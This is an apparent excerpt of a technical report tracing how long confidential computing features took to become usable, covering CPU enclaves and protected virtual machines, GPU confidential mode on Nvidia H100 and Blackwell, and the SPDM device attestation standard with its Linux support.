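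The public specification often appears long after the design freeze. AMD published its papers on SEV and SEV-SNP 14 months before the first chips with each feature. That is too little time to design and validate a server processor, so AMD must have settled the features before it described them. SGX was probably similar. Intel (2014) issued a second edition of its programming reference in October 2014, and Intel's (2015) slides from June 2015 still carried a notice that they covered products in the design phase, yet the first chips went on sale within months.

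Arm had to publish earlier because it mostly licenses designs for other companies to build into their chips. It released the CCA specification in June 2021. The Neoverse V3 core, a licensable design that supports CCA, followed about two years and eight months later, in February 2024. Microsoft took another year and nine months to turn that design into a working server, Cobalt 200, which it announced in November 2025. Apple and Google design security chips for their own phones, so they can work on the chip and the product at the same time.

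### Why the first chip is often hard to use

The first SGX chips set aside 128 megabytes of protected memory, of which enclaves could use about 93. That was enough for a few cryptographic keys but far too little for a large database. If an enclave needed more, the system had to repeatedly encrypt pages, move them to ordinary memory and bring them back, which slowed the program badly. The Xeon processors of 2021 raised the limit to as much as 512 gigabytes per processor.

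SGX faced other obstacles besides memory. The revision history of Intel's Linux developer guide begins with a release in May 2016, after the chips had gone on sale. On the early chips, an ordinary enclave would run only if Intel had approved the developer who signed it. Linux developers objected, and the SGX code they eventually accepted works only on processors that let the machine's owner choose the approved signers. Skylake chips, the first with SGX, did not allow this, so mainline Linux never supported SGX on them.

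SEV started with a different limit. Each protected virtual machine needs its own encryption key, and a first-generation EPYC processor could hold only 15 such keys. A server with dozens of customers could therefore protect only some of them at a time. The second generation, in 2019, raised the number to 509.

Intel first supplied TDX on Sapphire Rapids mainly through a few large cloud companies, so a bank that wanted to buy its own TDX servers had to wait about 11 months for Emerald Rapids.

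Cobalt 200 has CCA, but Microsoft does not appear to be selling it as a feature. Bilgin and Stemen mentioned it in the chip's announcement. When Microsoft opened a preview of Cobalt 200 virtual machines at its 2026 developer conference, it listed five families, none of them confidential, and did not mention CCA. It did advertise that memory encryption is on by default. That helps if someone steals a memory module or tries to read it directly, but it does not stop the host's own software from reading a guest's data, as CCA is meant to do.

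### Linux support as a separate delay

Linux support is considerably harder to build for the host than for the guest. A guest has to track which parts of its memory are private and exchange data with the outside without exposing them. On the host, Linux has a built-in hypervisor called KVM, whose developers originally assumed that the host could read and move any guest's memory, but it can't with SEV-SNP, TDX and CCA.

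Guest support for SEV-SNP and TDX therefore came much earlier than host support. *SEV-SNP Articles & Reviews*, a list of coverage by the Linux news site Phoronix, shows both among the features of Linux 5.19 in June 2022, seven months before the first TDX chip went on sale.

AMD got host support for SEV-SNP into mainline Linux in July 2024, 40 months after it launched the chip, the third-generation EPYC. In the meantime it kept its own modified copy of Linux. Phoronix's *AMD SEV-SNP Hypervisor Support Nears The Mainline Linux Kernel* describes a lengthy effort that started with the launch and had reached its fourteenth revision. The developers added part of the host code in Linux 6.9 and the KVM part in 6.11.

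TDX host support arrived in Linux's KVM on 29 May 2025, 28 months after the first chip with TDX. The *History log of /linux/arch/x86/kvm/vmx/tdx.h* records the KVM maintainer's joke that his request to add new code "only" contained TDX, which came to about 6,000 lines in more than 100 changes.

SGX took even longer. Corbet's *5.11 Merge window, part 1* (2020) reported that the code "finally made it into the kernel" after 41 revisions, five years after the first SGX chips. Until then, according to Phoronix's *After Years Of Work With 40+ Revisions*, Intel offered patches and a separately maintained version of Linux. Support for enclaves inside virtual machines followed in Linux 5.13.

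Fedora left TDX off even after mainline Linux accepted it, because anyone building Linux had to choose between TDX and kexec, a function that starts a new copy of Linux without restarting the machine. Administrators use kexec to find out why a server crashed, so Fedora could not give it up. A developer explained the conflict five weeks after the merge in *Bug 2376123*, a Fedora tracking report opened by Moloney (2025). *Backport TDX support for KVM*, a proposal to bring the code to an older enterprise version of Linux, left TDX off for the same reason. According to Fedora's *Confidential Virtualization Host for Intel TDX*, the project later solved the conflict by taking a fix from a development version. It also had to add access rules for a background service that TDX uses.

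The largest cloud companies did not have to wait for mainline Linux. Microsoft's cloud runs on the company's own hypervisor, so it could sell SEV-SNP virtual machines two years before mainline Linux could host them. Google maintains its own version of KVM. The delay affected companies that run standard Linux on their own servers, including their use of Nvidia's confidential GPU mode, which needs a protected virtual machine on the host processor.

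Arm's design shows how long the work can go on. In June 2025, Price (2025), in *[PATCH v9 00/43] arm64*, wrote that guest support was already in Linux 6.14 and posted a ninth revision of the host code. By October, reviewers had asked for a different interface, and Price agreed that a program running a protected virtual machine should set it up much as it would an ordinary one. The March 2026 revision had to follow a new major version of the RMM firmware, which Price called a significant change. The fifteenth revision, which Price posted in July 2026, still targeted a beta version of that firmware.

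Part of the work has since reached mainline. Kernel Dispatch's *Linux Kernel Daily* (2026) reported initial support for the RMM firmware in October 2026. But Phoronix's *AMD EPYC Zen 6 PML Support, ARM64 On s390 Merged*, which covers the KVM changes for the same release, mentions only more work on Arm confidential computing. A Linux server would therefore still need code from outside mainline to run a CCA guest, more than five years after Arm published the specification.

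### Intel's withdrawal of SGX from PCs

The spread of a security feature can also reverse. The 2015 chips brought SGX to ordinary PCs, and Intel kept it in its Core processors through the 10th generation, then dropped it from the 11th onwards. Many people learned of this in January 2022, when the technology press noticed it in a data sheet for the 12th generation. According to Hackaday, the notice was in a table on page 51 of a 184-page document.

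The best-known product affected was Ultra HD Blu-ray, the disc format for 4K films launched in the same year as the first SGX chips. gHacks' *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* (2022) explains that the industry's copy-protection rules required PCs to play the discs with SGX, which both the processor and the motherboard's firmware had to support. Intel confirmed that the discs could not play on systems with 11th-generation or newer Core processors. Someone who bought a 4K film on disc in 2016 and replaced their PC in 2022 could lose the ability to watch it, even with the same disc drive.

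No software update could restore the missing circuits. CyberLink, which makes the PowerDVD player, concluded that supporting the discs on newer processors and the latest versions of Windows was no longer feasible. It suggested that customers who wanted to keep watching them continue to use 7th- to 10th-generation processors. It also warned that changes to the surrounding software could end playback on those older chips too.

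Intel kept developing SGX for servers, but the share of new Core processors for PCs shipped with it fell to zero, and its installed share has shrunk as people replace their machines. Hackaday noted that researchers had found numerous vulnerabilities in SGX. Whatever Intel's reasons, the film industry had come to require a feature that one company could end without the industry's agreement.

### Whether later designs arrived faster

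Measured from each public specification, the intervals are as follows. SEV-ES is left out because it extended SEV on the same line of chips.

| Design | Years to first chip | Years to mainstream server chip | Years to general cloud offering | Years to Linux host support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGX (2013) | about 2 | 7.6 | about 7 | 7.3 |
| SEV (2016) | 1.2 | 1.2 | about 4.5 | 1.8 |
| SEV-SNP (2020) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
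| TDX (2020) | 2.4 | 3.3 | about 4 | 4.8 |
| CCA (2021) | 4.4 | 4.4 | over 5 | over 5 |

The time from specification to first chip did not shrink. AMD took 14 months both times, TDX took twice as long, and CCA took almost four times as long. Five designs from three companies are too few to establish a trend, and the companies published at different stages of their work. AMD's products were nearly finished when it announced them, so its 14 months reflect when it chose to publish. CCA's 4.4 years include most of the design work, so they are a better guide to how long a feature would take if no chipmaker has begun to build it.

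Cloud providers adopted SEV-SNP faster than SEV, probably because by 2020 Google and Microsoft already had confidential computing products to add it to. That advantage did not carry over to TDX, partly because its first release was restricted. Microsoft did not make TDX virtual machines on fifth-generation Xeon processors generally available until February 2026, more than two years after the chips launched.

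Linux host support took longer for each successive design that protects whole virtual machines. SEV was the easiest because it left the host in charge of the guest's memory, even though the contents were encrypted. The later designs take away some of that control, so developers had to change KVM more deeply. In early 2024, they added a shared way to handle guest memory that the host cannot read, which both SEV-SNP and TDX use. Price's revisions for Arm also build on it, so part of the work done for the first such design should not have to be repeated.

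Extending an existing design can go much faster. Intel's SGX2 extension to SGX lets an enclave gain and release memory while it runs. According to Phoronix's *Intel SGX2 Support Coming With Linux 6.0*, Intel's engineers began posting the Linux code at the end of 2021, and it was ready for mainline by the middle of 2022. The original SGX code took several years of review to reach that point.

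## Confidential computing on data-center GPUs

A trusted execution environment (TEE) in a server's main processor stops protecting data once the data moves to a GPU. Nvidia aimed to extend that protection to the GPU with confidential computing on the H100, a data-centre GPU announced in March 2022. Production software for the feature came 23 months after the announcement, and the first general cloud offering came 30 months after it. For another seven months, customers could protect only one GPU in each virtual machine, too few for the largest AI models. Once the chip was available, customers still had to wait for new firmware and drivers, for Intel and AMD processors that could protect a whole virtual machine, and for a way to protect several GPUs together.

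### What a GPU lacked

An ordinary GPU takes its instructions from a driver, a program that runs as part of the server's operating system. The driver allocates GPU memory and writes the page tables, which determine what memory each program can reach. As Volos, Vaswani and Bruno (2018) explained in *Graviton*, anyone who controls the server can therefore give their own program access to a customer's data on the GPU, and can also read or change data and commands on PCIe, the connection between the main processor and the GPU.

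The three researchers proposed Graviton as a fix. The driver would have to send every request for memory through the GPU's command processor, the part that receives work, which would record who owned each piece and refuse access to anyone else. The customer's program would run in a TEE on the main processor, such as an SGX enclave, and encrypt whatever it sent to the GPU. The researchers left the GPU's own memory unencrypted because server GPUs stack it in the same package as the computing cores, where an attacker would find it extremely hard to tap the connections. This let them avoid changes to the cores and the memory controller that could have slowed the GPU badly. No existing chip had the circuits Graviton needed, so they emulated them on ordinary Nvidia GPUs and measured a slowdown of 17 to 33%, mostly from encryption.

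To avoid new silicon, Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) built Honeycomb, a software-based GPU TEE. They noted that many earlier proposals needed hardware changes that "have a long lead time to deploy".

Microsoft, where two of Graviton's designers worked, collaborated with Nvidia to build confidential computing into GPU hardware. Fournet's 2024 slides, *Confidential Computing*, date this work from 2020. Its first result was a feature of the A100, the generation before the H100. According to Microsoft's *Powering the next generation of trustworthy AI in a confidential cloud*, the A100 could close off a region of its memory, encrypt traffic with the host and sign a report on its own firmware. By about March 2022, Microsoft had opened a private preview with up to four A100s per virtual machine. It expected the H100's generation, Hopper, to protect data and models against tampering as well as disclosure.

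### What the H100 added

Nvidia's *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Secure and Trustworthy AI* describes the process from start-up to shutdown. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The server's operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. The GPU's firmware wipes its memory.
2. A hardware root of trust, a part of the chip that everything else relies on, checks and measures the firmware as it loads. Each H100 has its own private key, which Nvidia burns into fuses on the chip.
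3. The firmware sets up a hardware firewall around most of the GPU's memory. According to Fournet, the firewall keeps the main processor out of the protected region, and a second one keeps out other GPUs connected by NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between GPUs.
4. The driver, now running inside a protected virtual machine, opens an encrypted SPDM session with the GPU and requests a signed attestation report.
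5. The customer's software checks that the GPU's certificate leads back to Nvidia, that Nvidia has not revoked it, and that the measurements match approved firmware. Nvidia runs an online service for this. Customers can also do the check themselves, but their local revocation data may be out of date.
6. The customer's program starts. The main processor does not let the GPU read the virtual machine's memory, so the driver encrypts the data and places it in a shared area called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies the data from there and decrypts it inside the firewall.
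7. When the customer finishes, the operator resets the GPU, and the firmware wipes the memory again.

If a hospital rents an H100 in confidential-computing mode to transcribe recordings of consultations, the cloud company's staff can see encrypted traffic in the bounce buffer but not the recordings or the text. Inside the GPU, the program works on unencrypted data at full speed. The GPU turns off its performance counters in this mode because an attacker could use them to infer something about the data.

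The hospital does have to run the check in step 5. In confidential mode the driver refuses work until someone marks the GPU as ready, and Nvidia (2024) notes in its release notes that a user can do this by hand without checking the report. (An H100 can thus produce an attestation report, even though Fleet Intelligence does not use it.)

Nvidia moved the driver inside the protected virtual machine, whereas Graviton had treated it as a possible attacker. Fournet's requirements include running existing programs unmodified and having Nvidia use one driver for both modes. This design means the H100's protection needs a main processor with AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, counts this dependence among the design's structural limits.

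### From the announcement to the cloud

The intervals below run from the H100's announcement on 22 March 2022 (Nvidia, *The New Engine for World's AI Infrastructure*, 2022) because no document in this history quite qualifies as a first public specification. Graviton was a research design that Nvidia did not build as published. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), an outside security study, found that Nvidia leaves many technical details undefined and keeps most of the implementation closed.

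| Step | Date | Months after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Volos and colleagues publish Graviton | October 2018 | 41 before |
| Nvidia announces the H100 | March 2022 | 0 |
| Early access to the software | July 2023 | 16 |
| Production software, one GPU per virtual machine | February 2024 | 23 |
| General availability on Microsoft Azure | September 2024 | 30 |
| Eight H100s per virtual machine | April 2025 | 37 |
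| General availability on Google Cloud | July 2025 | 40 |

In the 41 months before the announcement, the idea went from a research paper to a chip design. Fournet's start date of 2020 suggests that the joint work began more than a year after the paper. The feature needed new circuits, so it had to fit Nvidia's release schedule, which put the A100's generation in 2020 and Hopper in 2022.

Nvidia spent part of the next 16 months bringing the H100 to market. It also had to write new firmware and microcode, add encrypted paths to the driver for CUDA, its programming platform, and set up the attestation service. The first release of confidential computing, in July 2023, was a private preview. AMD had been selling processors with SEV-SNP since 2021, but Nvidia's example set-up used a development version of Linux and a special branch of the virtual machine software. Only selected customers could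 use Intel's equivalent, TDX.

Nvidia spent the seven months to February 2024 improving performance and hardening the driver. The production release still allowed only one GPU per virtual machine and could not replace an encryption key while the machine was running. A key is safe for only a certain amount of data, so a customer who reached that limit had to restart the machine. Nvidia's general-access announcement, which the company dates to April 2024, still listed modified versions of Linux for both AMD and Intel servers.

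Microsoft announced H100 confidential virtual machines at its Ignite conference in 2023 and made them generally available on 24 September 2024 (Hande 2024, *General Availability*). According to Su's Nvidia post, *Now in General Availability*, Microsoft was the first cloud provider to offer the H100 with confidential computing. The service used AMD processors and started in two regions. Microsoft has its own hypervisor, so it did not have to wait for mainline Linux, but it still had to work on the connection between GPU and guest. Fournet describes changes to Microsoft's virtualisation software and to Linux.

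Google took ten months longer. Its H100 machines had Intel processors, so it needed TDX. Google Cloud's *Release notes* list TDX as generally available on ordinary virtual machines in September 2024, in preview with the H100 in April 2025, and generally available with the H100 on 31 July 2025. An editor's note on the original announcement, *Expanded Confidential Computing portfolio and introducing Confidential Accelerators for AI workloads* (Lugani and Porter, 2024), dates the preview to October 2024. The release notes are probably the better guide because they record changes by date, although Google may have admitted a few customers earlier. Google had announced the plan in April 2024, so even with the GPU software finished, it took more than 15 months to make the service generally available.

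### Protecting several GPUs together

Hande recommended Microsoft's single-GPU service for small to medium-sized models. Larger models do not fit in the memory of one GPU, so companies split them across several GPUs that constantly exchange data over NVLink. Hopper has no circuits to encrypt this traffic at full speed.

Nvidia released a mode called Protected PCIe for Hopper GPUs in April 2025. It gives a single virtual machine all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them, and the attestation report covers the switches too. Nvidia left NVLink unencrypted in this mode to improve performance, so someone who can physically tap the links could in principle read the data on them. This matters more if the suspected attacker owns the server.

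The next generation, Blackwell, has encryption circuits in NVLink itself, but the software again came later and in stages. Nvidia (2025) listed production support for the Blackwell B200 in its August 2025 release notes, but only for one GPU per virtual machine and without key replacement, the same two limits as the first H100 release. A reply in *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, promised the encrypted eight-GPU mode for a later release, and a user then reported that it worked with a newer driver. By June 2026, researchers were publishing measurements of this mode. Nvidia now describes protection for up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs.

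The RTX PRO 6000, a cheaper Blackwell card, encrypts data on its way to and from memory because its memory sits outside the GPU package, where Graviton's argument for leaving memory unencrypted does not apply. Google made a service with this card generally available on 7 August 2026. The service's release notes list the CPU's protection as plain SEV rather than the stronger SEV-SNP.

Nvidia extended protection to a whole rack with Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. VentureBeat reported that the Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every connection across its 72 GPUs and 36 main processors. Nvidia designs those processors itself, so here it does not have to wait for Intel or AMD. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported in January that the rack was due in the second half of the year, and by August Nvidia described it as in full production.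 Full production of the rack does not mean that the software needed for rack-scale protection has been released. For both Hopper and Blackwell, the first production software covered only one GPU.

### Other makers' accelerators

Others besides Nvidia worked on the problem. Fournet's slides list several research designs, including one from 2022 for chips made by the British company Graphcore. He labels it fully disaggregated, which suggests it relied less on the main processor than Nvidia's design does.

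Products were slower to appear. When Microsoft opened its H100 service in September 2024, an AMD vice-president called it the industry's first confidential AI service. AMD sells AI accelerators, but it supplied the main processor for this service. Google has its own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), but the only accelerators in its Confidential VM release notes up to September 2026 are the two Nvidia models. Google may protect TPUs in other ways for its own services, but the notes list no option for cloud customers to rent a TPU in a confidential virtual machine.

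### What the protection costs in speed

Confidential mode causes almost no slowdown in the GPU's own calculations. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) timed matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI models, on a Blackwell B300 and found confidential mode within 0.2% of normal speed. Transfers between the virtual machine and the GPU are slower because software has to encrypt data and commands and pass them through the bounce buffer. On the first H100 release, Nvidia measured this path at roughly 4 gigabytes a second. At that rate, loading a 60-gigabyte model would take about 15 seconds, which hardly matters if the model then runs for a week.

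Frequent small transfers matter more because they can add encryption time to every step of producing text. If that time stays fixed, the percentage slowdown shrinks when larger batches lengthen each step and grows when faster GPUs shorten it. In a hypothetical server where each step takes 10 milliseconds of GPU time and encryption adds 1 millisecond, each step takes 10% longer. If the server handles more users' requests in the same batch and the GPU time grows to 40 milliseconds, the slowdown falls to 2.5%. If a faster GPU instead cuts the original 10 milliseconds to 4, the slowdown rises to 25%.

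Published measurements follow this pattern:

| Source | Hardware | Model or software | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volos and colleagues, 2018 | Emulated on Nvidia Titan GPUs | Machine-learning benchmarks | 17–33% |
| Hande, 2024 | One H100, AMD processor | Several models on vLLM | Negligible for most, higher for small models |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) | One H100, Intel processor | Mistral-7B | About 21% longer response times |
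| Same study | Same | Qwen3-30B-A3B | About 27–30% longer response times |
| *The Serialized Bridge*, 2026 | RTX PRO 6000 | vLLM | About 10% |
| Same study | B300 | vLLM | About 26% |
| Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | B200, Intel processor | Well-configured software | About 1–3% lower throughput |
| Same study | Same | Standard software | 30–40% |

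vLLM is a widely used program for running language models. Its normal method overlaps many transfers to save time, but *The Serialized Bridge* found that in confidential mode they have to go one after another. This explains why the same software lost more on the much faster B300 than on the RTX PRO 6000.

The rows use different measures. The H100 study with Intel processors measured how long users waited when requests were sent at fixed rates, while Asad and Grunseid measured how much work the server completed. Hande advised using larger batches or longer inputs, which fits the arithmetic above. Asad and Grunseid identify a second source of overhead for Blackwell, which grows with the share of time that GPUs spend exchanging encrypted data over NVLink.

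Nvidia claims up to 98% of normal speed on Blackwell, and Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, come close to that with careful configuration. Both companies have a commercial interest in reporting a small performance loss. But Asad and Grunseid also report a 30 to 40% loss with standard software, which is consistent with the 26% loss in *The Serialized Bridge*. A company that turns on confidential computing without reworking its software should probably expect a loss in this higher range.

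### How much of it is in use

Nvidia, Microsoft and Google did not state in their announcements how many GPUs run in confidential mode, so the active share cannot be calculated from them. Nvidia called its early-access release an overwhelming success without giving a number. Hande reported that OpenAI had tested Microsoft's service for turning speech into text and that the Royal Bank of Canada wanted to use it to protect sensitive data during AI work. These examples show interest in the service, and some date from the preview.

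The technical limits suggest that the share of GPUs running in confidential mode was low, at least until 2025. The feature is off on an H100 unless the operator turns it on, and before April 2025 Nvidia's production software could protect only one GPU per virtual machine. The August 2025 release notes also list confidential mode as incompatible with GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read a GPU's memory directly. Large training runs across many servers commonly depend on GPUDirect RDMA, so a company training a model on thousands of H100s had a strong reason to leave confidential mode off.

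## SPDM: attestation between devices from different makers

In December 2019, DMTF published version 1.0 of the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), its common method for checking the parts inside a server. Cisco reported about two years later that it had implemented SPDM in its servers, but in mid-2026 developers were still reviewing the code that would let mainline Linux use it to authenticate a device. DMTF had set out to make SPDM work on existing chips, so the delay probably came from the software and agreement that SPDM also required.

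### Why servers need a common method

A network card can read and write a server's memory directly, so malicious firmware on the card may be able to reach data beyond network traffic. Ponnuru, an engineer at Dell, wrote in *Platform Security* (2020) that an attacker could alter a part's firmware before delivery, insert a malicious part or attach a probe to the wires between parts.

Without a common method, each server maker would have to agree with each supplier on how to check its devices, so five server makers and ten suppliers could need up to 50 separate arrangements. With a shared protocol, each company implements it once, for a total of 15 implementations. But attestation works only if both sides have implemented the protocol, because the server has to send SPDM requests and the card has to answer them.

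### One exchange, message by message

Suppose a server's management controller wants to check a new network card. In SPDM's terms, the controller is the requester and the card is the responder. DMTF's architecture slides describe the messages up to step 7:

1. **Version.** The controller asks which versions of SPDM the card supports, and both use one that they have in common.
2. **Capabilities.** The card reports which optional functions it has, such as signing its measurements.
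3. **Algorithms.** The controller lists the cryptographic algorithms it accepts, and the card picks from the list. If the controller accepts SHA-384 and SHA3-384, and the card supports SHA-256 and SHA-384, they use SHA-384.
4. **Digests.** The card sends a hash of each certificate chain it holds. If the controller recognises the hash from an earlier check, it can skip the next step.
5. **Certificate.** The controller downloads the chain, in pieces if the card has little memory, and checks its signatures.
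6. **Challenge.** The controller sends a 256-bit random number, and the card returns a signature made with its private key.
7. **Measurements.** The card sends its measurements, signed if it supports that.
8. **Secure session.** From version 1.1, the two can agree on a shared secret key and encrypt what they send afterwards.

The signature in step 6 covers more than the random number. The card computes

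*signature* = Sign( *private key*, H( *A* ‖ *B* ‖ *C* ) )

where *A* is all the messages from steps 1 to 3, *B* those from steps 4 and 5, and *C* the challenge and the card's reply up to the signature. The controller computes the same hash from its own record of the conversation. If an attacker between them had deleted the stronger algorithms from the controller's list, the two records would differ and the signature would fail.

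A card can pass all of this and still mislead the controller. SPDM 1.0 allows a device to return measurements that it computed at its last reset, so they would not reflect later changes to the running firmware. A hostile card could also forward the challenge to a genuine card elsewhere and relay the answer. Gunthorpe (2026), in a discussion among Linux developers, argued that a key exchange, which version 1.0 lacked, is the only way to prevent this, because the relaying card never learns the shared key.

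### From USB chargers to an ISO standard

Part of SPDM comes from the USB Authentication specification, which lets a device such as a phone check that a charger or cable is genuine. In September 2018, DMTF's task force set out its aims in *Security Requirements for PMCI Standards and Protocols*. It wanted a specification that needed no changes to existing silicon and that other standards bodies could refer to. It planned a draft for December 2018 and version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2019.

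The draft, version 0.9, is dated 30 May 2019 (DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model Specification*, 2019), and version 1.0 is dated 22 December 2019. The draft carried a warning that it might change profoundly, so December 2019 is the fairer date for the first public specification. By that date the work had taken 15 months instead of about six, even with a proven protocol to borrow from. Version 1.0 credits 24 people from 11 companies, including server makers such as Dell and Lenovo and suppliers such as Broadcom and Mellanox.

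| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | December 2019 | Authentication and measurements |
| 1.1 | 2020 | Secure sessions, checks in both directions |
| 1.2 | between August 2021 and January 2022 | Installing certificates, splitting large messages |
| 1.3 | by October 2023 | Event notices, several keys per device |
| 1.4 | May 2025 | Algorithms meant to resist quantum computers |

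*SPDM Post-Quantum, Authorization, and Storage* (2025), from the storage industry association SNIA, summarizes these additions. None of these versions forced companies to start over, as TPM 2.0 did. The minor versions are meant to stay compatible, and the opening messages let a new server find a version that an old card also supports.

Version 1.4 may still mean another wait for hardware, because makers have to put the new algorithms into devices and give each device a matching key and certificate. In statements that StorageNewsletter collected in 2025, Intel called resistance to quantum computers a goal for its platforms "in the coming years".

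In February 2026 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* as ISO/IEC 25706. They adopted four DMTF documents through a procedure for existing specifications from outside bodies. The collection includes event notices and support for several keys, so its SPDM text is at least version 1.3. Publication came more than six years after version 1.0 and did not technically change devices already on sale, but it may make SPDM easier to cite in laws and purchasing rules.

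### The PCI Express documents that build on SPDM

PCI Express (PCIe) connects most network cards and fast drives to the processor, as well as GPUs. The industry group PCI-SIG, which publishes its specification, added three security functions that rely on SPDM or on one another:

- **Component Measurement and Authentication (CMA)** defines how to run SPDM with a PCIe device. The specification requires the device's certificate to include its vendor, model and serial number. According to Wunner (2026), a Linux developer, this stops a device from using another device's certificate unless it also imitates the other's identity on the PCIe connection.
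- **Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE)** encrypts the traffic between the processor and the device, with keys that the two sides can agree through SPDM. It needs encryption circuits at both ends of the link, so firmware alone cannot add it.
- **TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP)** lets a protected virtual machine accept a device, or part of one, as trusted. Williams (2024), a Linux developer at Intel, explained that the device can then reach the virtual machine's private memory under designs such as TDX and SEV-SNP.

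TDISP would let a GPU work without the bounce buffer that the H100 relies on, but only if the processor, device, firmware and operating system all support it. CMA, which checks a card's identity, needs much less support, so companies could start using it years before TDISP.

### What had to change around the device

The table counts from version 1.0 to later steps in the software and standards that SPDM needs.

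| Step | Date | Years from December 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Linux can carry messages on the management network (5.15) | October 2021 | 1.9 |
| Linux can use the PCIe mailbox (6.0) | October 2022 | 2.8 |
| Design for SPDM in OpenBMC | June 2023 | 3.5 |
| First full set of Linux patches for PCIe device authentication | September 2023 | 3.8 |
| Specification for SPDM over storage connections | May 2025 | 5.4 |
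| Linux framework for trusted PCIe devices merged | December 2025 | 6.0 |
| Linux device authentication | in review, June 2026 | over 6.5 |

To support SPDM, a device needs a private key, a certificate and a trustworthy way to measure its own firmware. DMTF declared all three outside the specification's scope, so a drive maker still had to set up a certificate authority, put a key into every drive on the production line and decide which part of the drive would take the measurements.

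SPDM needs a transport to carry its messages. DMTF first mapped it to the Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP), which connects a server's management controller to its parts. PCIe devices can also use a mailbox, a small area where the host leaves a request and collects the answer. According to SNIA, neither MCTP nor the PCIe mailbox was available for drives on SAS and SATA, two older storage connections, and storage is a large share of the devices in many systems. Operators had no standard way to check these drives for more than five years after SPDM 1.0.

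**The management controller** is a small computer on the motherboard that stays on when the server is off. It is a natural place to run the checks because it does not depend on the main operating system. OpenBMC is open-source firmware for these controllers. According to Sun (2023), *Redfish SPDM Attestation Support*, OpenBMC needed a new background program to communicate with the devices, four new internal interfaces and new pages in its web service. Its existing certificate manager could handle only one certificate and was designed to have access to the private key, but a server with four GPUs has four certificates, and the private keys should never leave the devices. The controller also could not detect whether a device with a PCIe mailbox supported SPDM, so someone had to supply a list of models. When Sun last updated the design, in October 2023, the web service's support was experimental.

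### Device authentication in Linux

Developers discussed SPDM support at the 2022 Linux Plumbers Conference, when they had only a proof of concept. Slides from the session, *SPDM & Device Attestation*, list several unsettled questions, including whether Linux should support SPDM at all and whether the kernel, the core of the operating system, should handle certificates itself.

Leaving authentication to an ordinary program, the usual approach, fails when a computer wakes from sleep. A device loses its SPDM state in a full reset, so Linux has to authenticate it again, and Wunner explained that this must happen before ordinary programs are running. If the program were stored on the drive awaiting the check, the computer could get stuck. Putting SPDM in the kernel brings a different risk, because the kernel would have to interpret messages from devices it does not yet trust, following a specification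 that had grown to almost 250 pages by version 1.3.

Wunner posted his first patches in September 2023 and a second version in June 2024. Meanwhile, Williams and others were building a separate framework for protected virtual machines, in which security firmware on the processor runs the SPDM exchange. Linux merged that framework in December 2025. *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication* (Williams, 2025) reports that three processor vendors had working implementations but that the merge included only AMD's. It could set up link encryption but did not yet authenticate devices. In February 2026 Williams wrote, in a message Wunner quoted, that the AMD code still gave the host no way to attest the device.

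The two efforts also conflicted. In *PCI Device Authentication & Encryption*, Poirier (2025) pointed out that Wunner's code restarted authentication whenever a device reset, which disrupted the SPDM session that the other framework depended on. They also had different ways of reporting a device as "authenticated". Poirier proposed merging the two efforts.

*Rust implementation of SPDM* (Francis, 2026), posted in May 2026, fits PCIe authentication into the newer framework. Francis chose Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, because of the risk from untrusted messages. He called his code the smallest SPDM implementation that could go into Linux. The user can see that a device has been authenticated, but the code does not yet pass on certificates or measurements, so an outside verifier could not check the result. Francis tested it on an emulated drive. A second version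 was still in review on 23 June 2026.

Operators can get SPDM checks without waiting for Linux to support them. A server maker can build the checks into its own management controller, and Nvidia's GPU driver runs its own SPDM session. These options are less useful to a company that installs standard Linux on servers from several makers, because each maker's controller may report different things about different parts.

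### Announced support and actual checks

In January 2022 DMTF published statements of support from nine companies. Only Cisco clearly described finished work, writing that it "has implemented" SPDM in its UCS server line and would extend it to more of the range. Hewlett Packard Enterprise said it looked forward to supporting SPDM in "upcoming servers", where its management controller would check option cards. IBM called SPDM critical to the future of its servers, and Dell and Broadcom described what the standard would let them offer customers. The first servers with SPDM therefore appeared no later than January 2022, and Cisco may have shipped them somewhat earlier.

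A device may also support only part of the protocol. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* (2025), which covers its network cards, lists SPDM 1.1. But all the commands it lists already existed in version 1.0, and key exchange is not among them. A card that supports only these commands can prove its identity and sign its measurements but can't set up an encrypted SPDM session.

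None of these documents gives the number of servers on which an operator checks the answers, so they cannot establish an active share. To run the checks, the operator needs correct hashes for every firmware version it allows. If a data centre had parts from five suppliers, and each released four firmware updates a year, the operator would need 20 new sets of hashes a year. The operator also has to decide what happens when a card fails a check, since DMTF left such policies to others. Rejecting the card protects the data but may take a server out of service because of a missing hash.

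Authorisation, the rules for who may carry out a protected action such as a firmware update, is further behind. DMTF's 2018 plan put it off, and the specification was still unpublished at the time of SNIA's conference in September 2025.

### Microsoft's Cerberus and other private designs

The largest cloud companies built their own systems first. Microsoft presented Project Cerberus in 2017, two years before SPDM 1.0, and contributed the design to the Open Compute Project, a group that shares designs for data-centre hardware. Cerberus is a security microcontroller that sits between a processor and the memory chip holding its firmware. It checks the firmware before the processor can load it and answers challenges from elsewhere in the server, using a protocol Microsoft defined. Google also announced its own security chip, Titan, in 2017.

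Microsoft could move early because it specifies its own servers, buys parts in very large numbers and writes the software that checks them. It did not need 11 companies to agree on a message format. But a supplier that sells a card to Microsoft, Google and Dell might have to support a different protocol for each.

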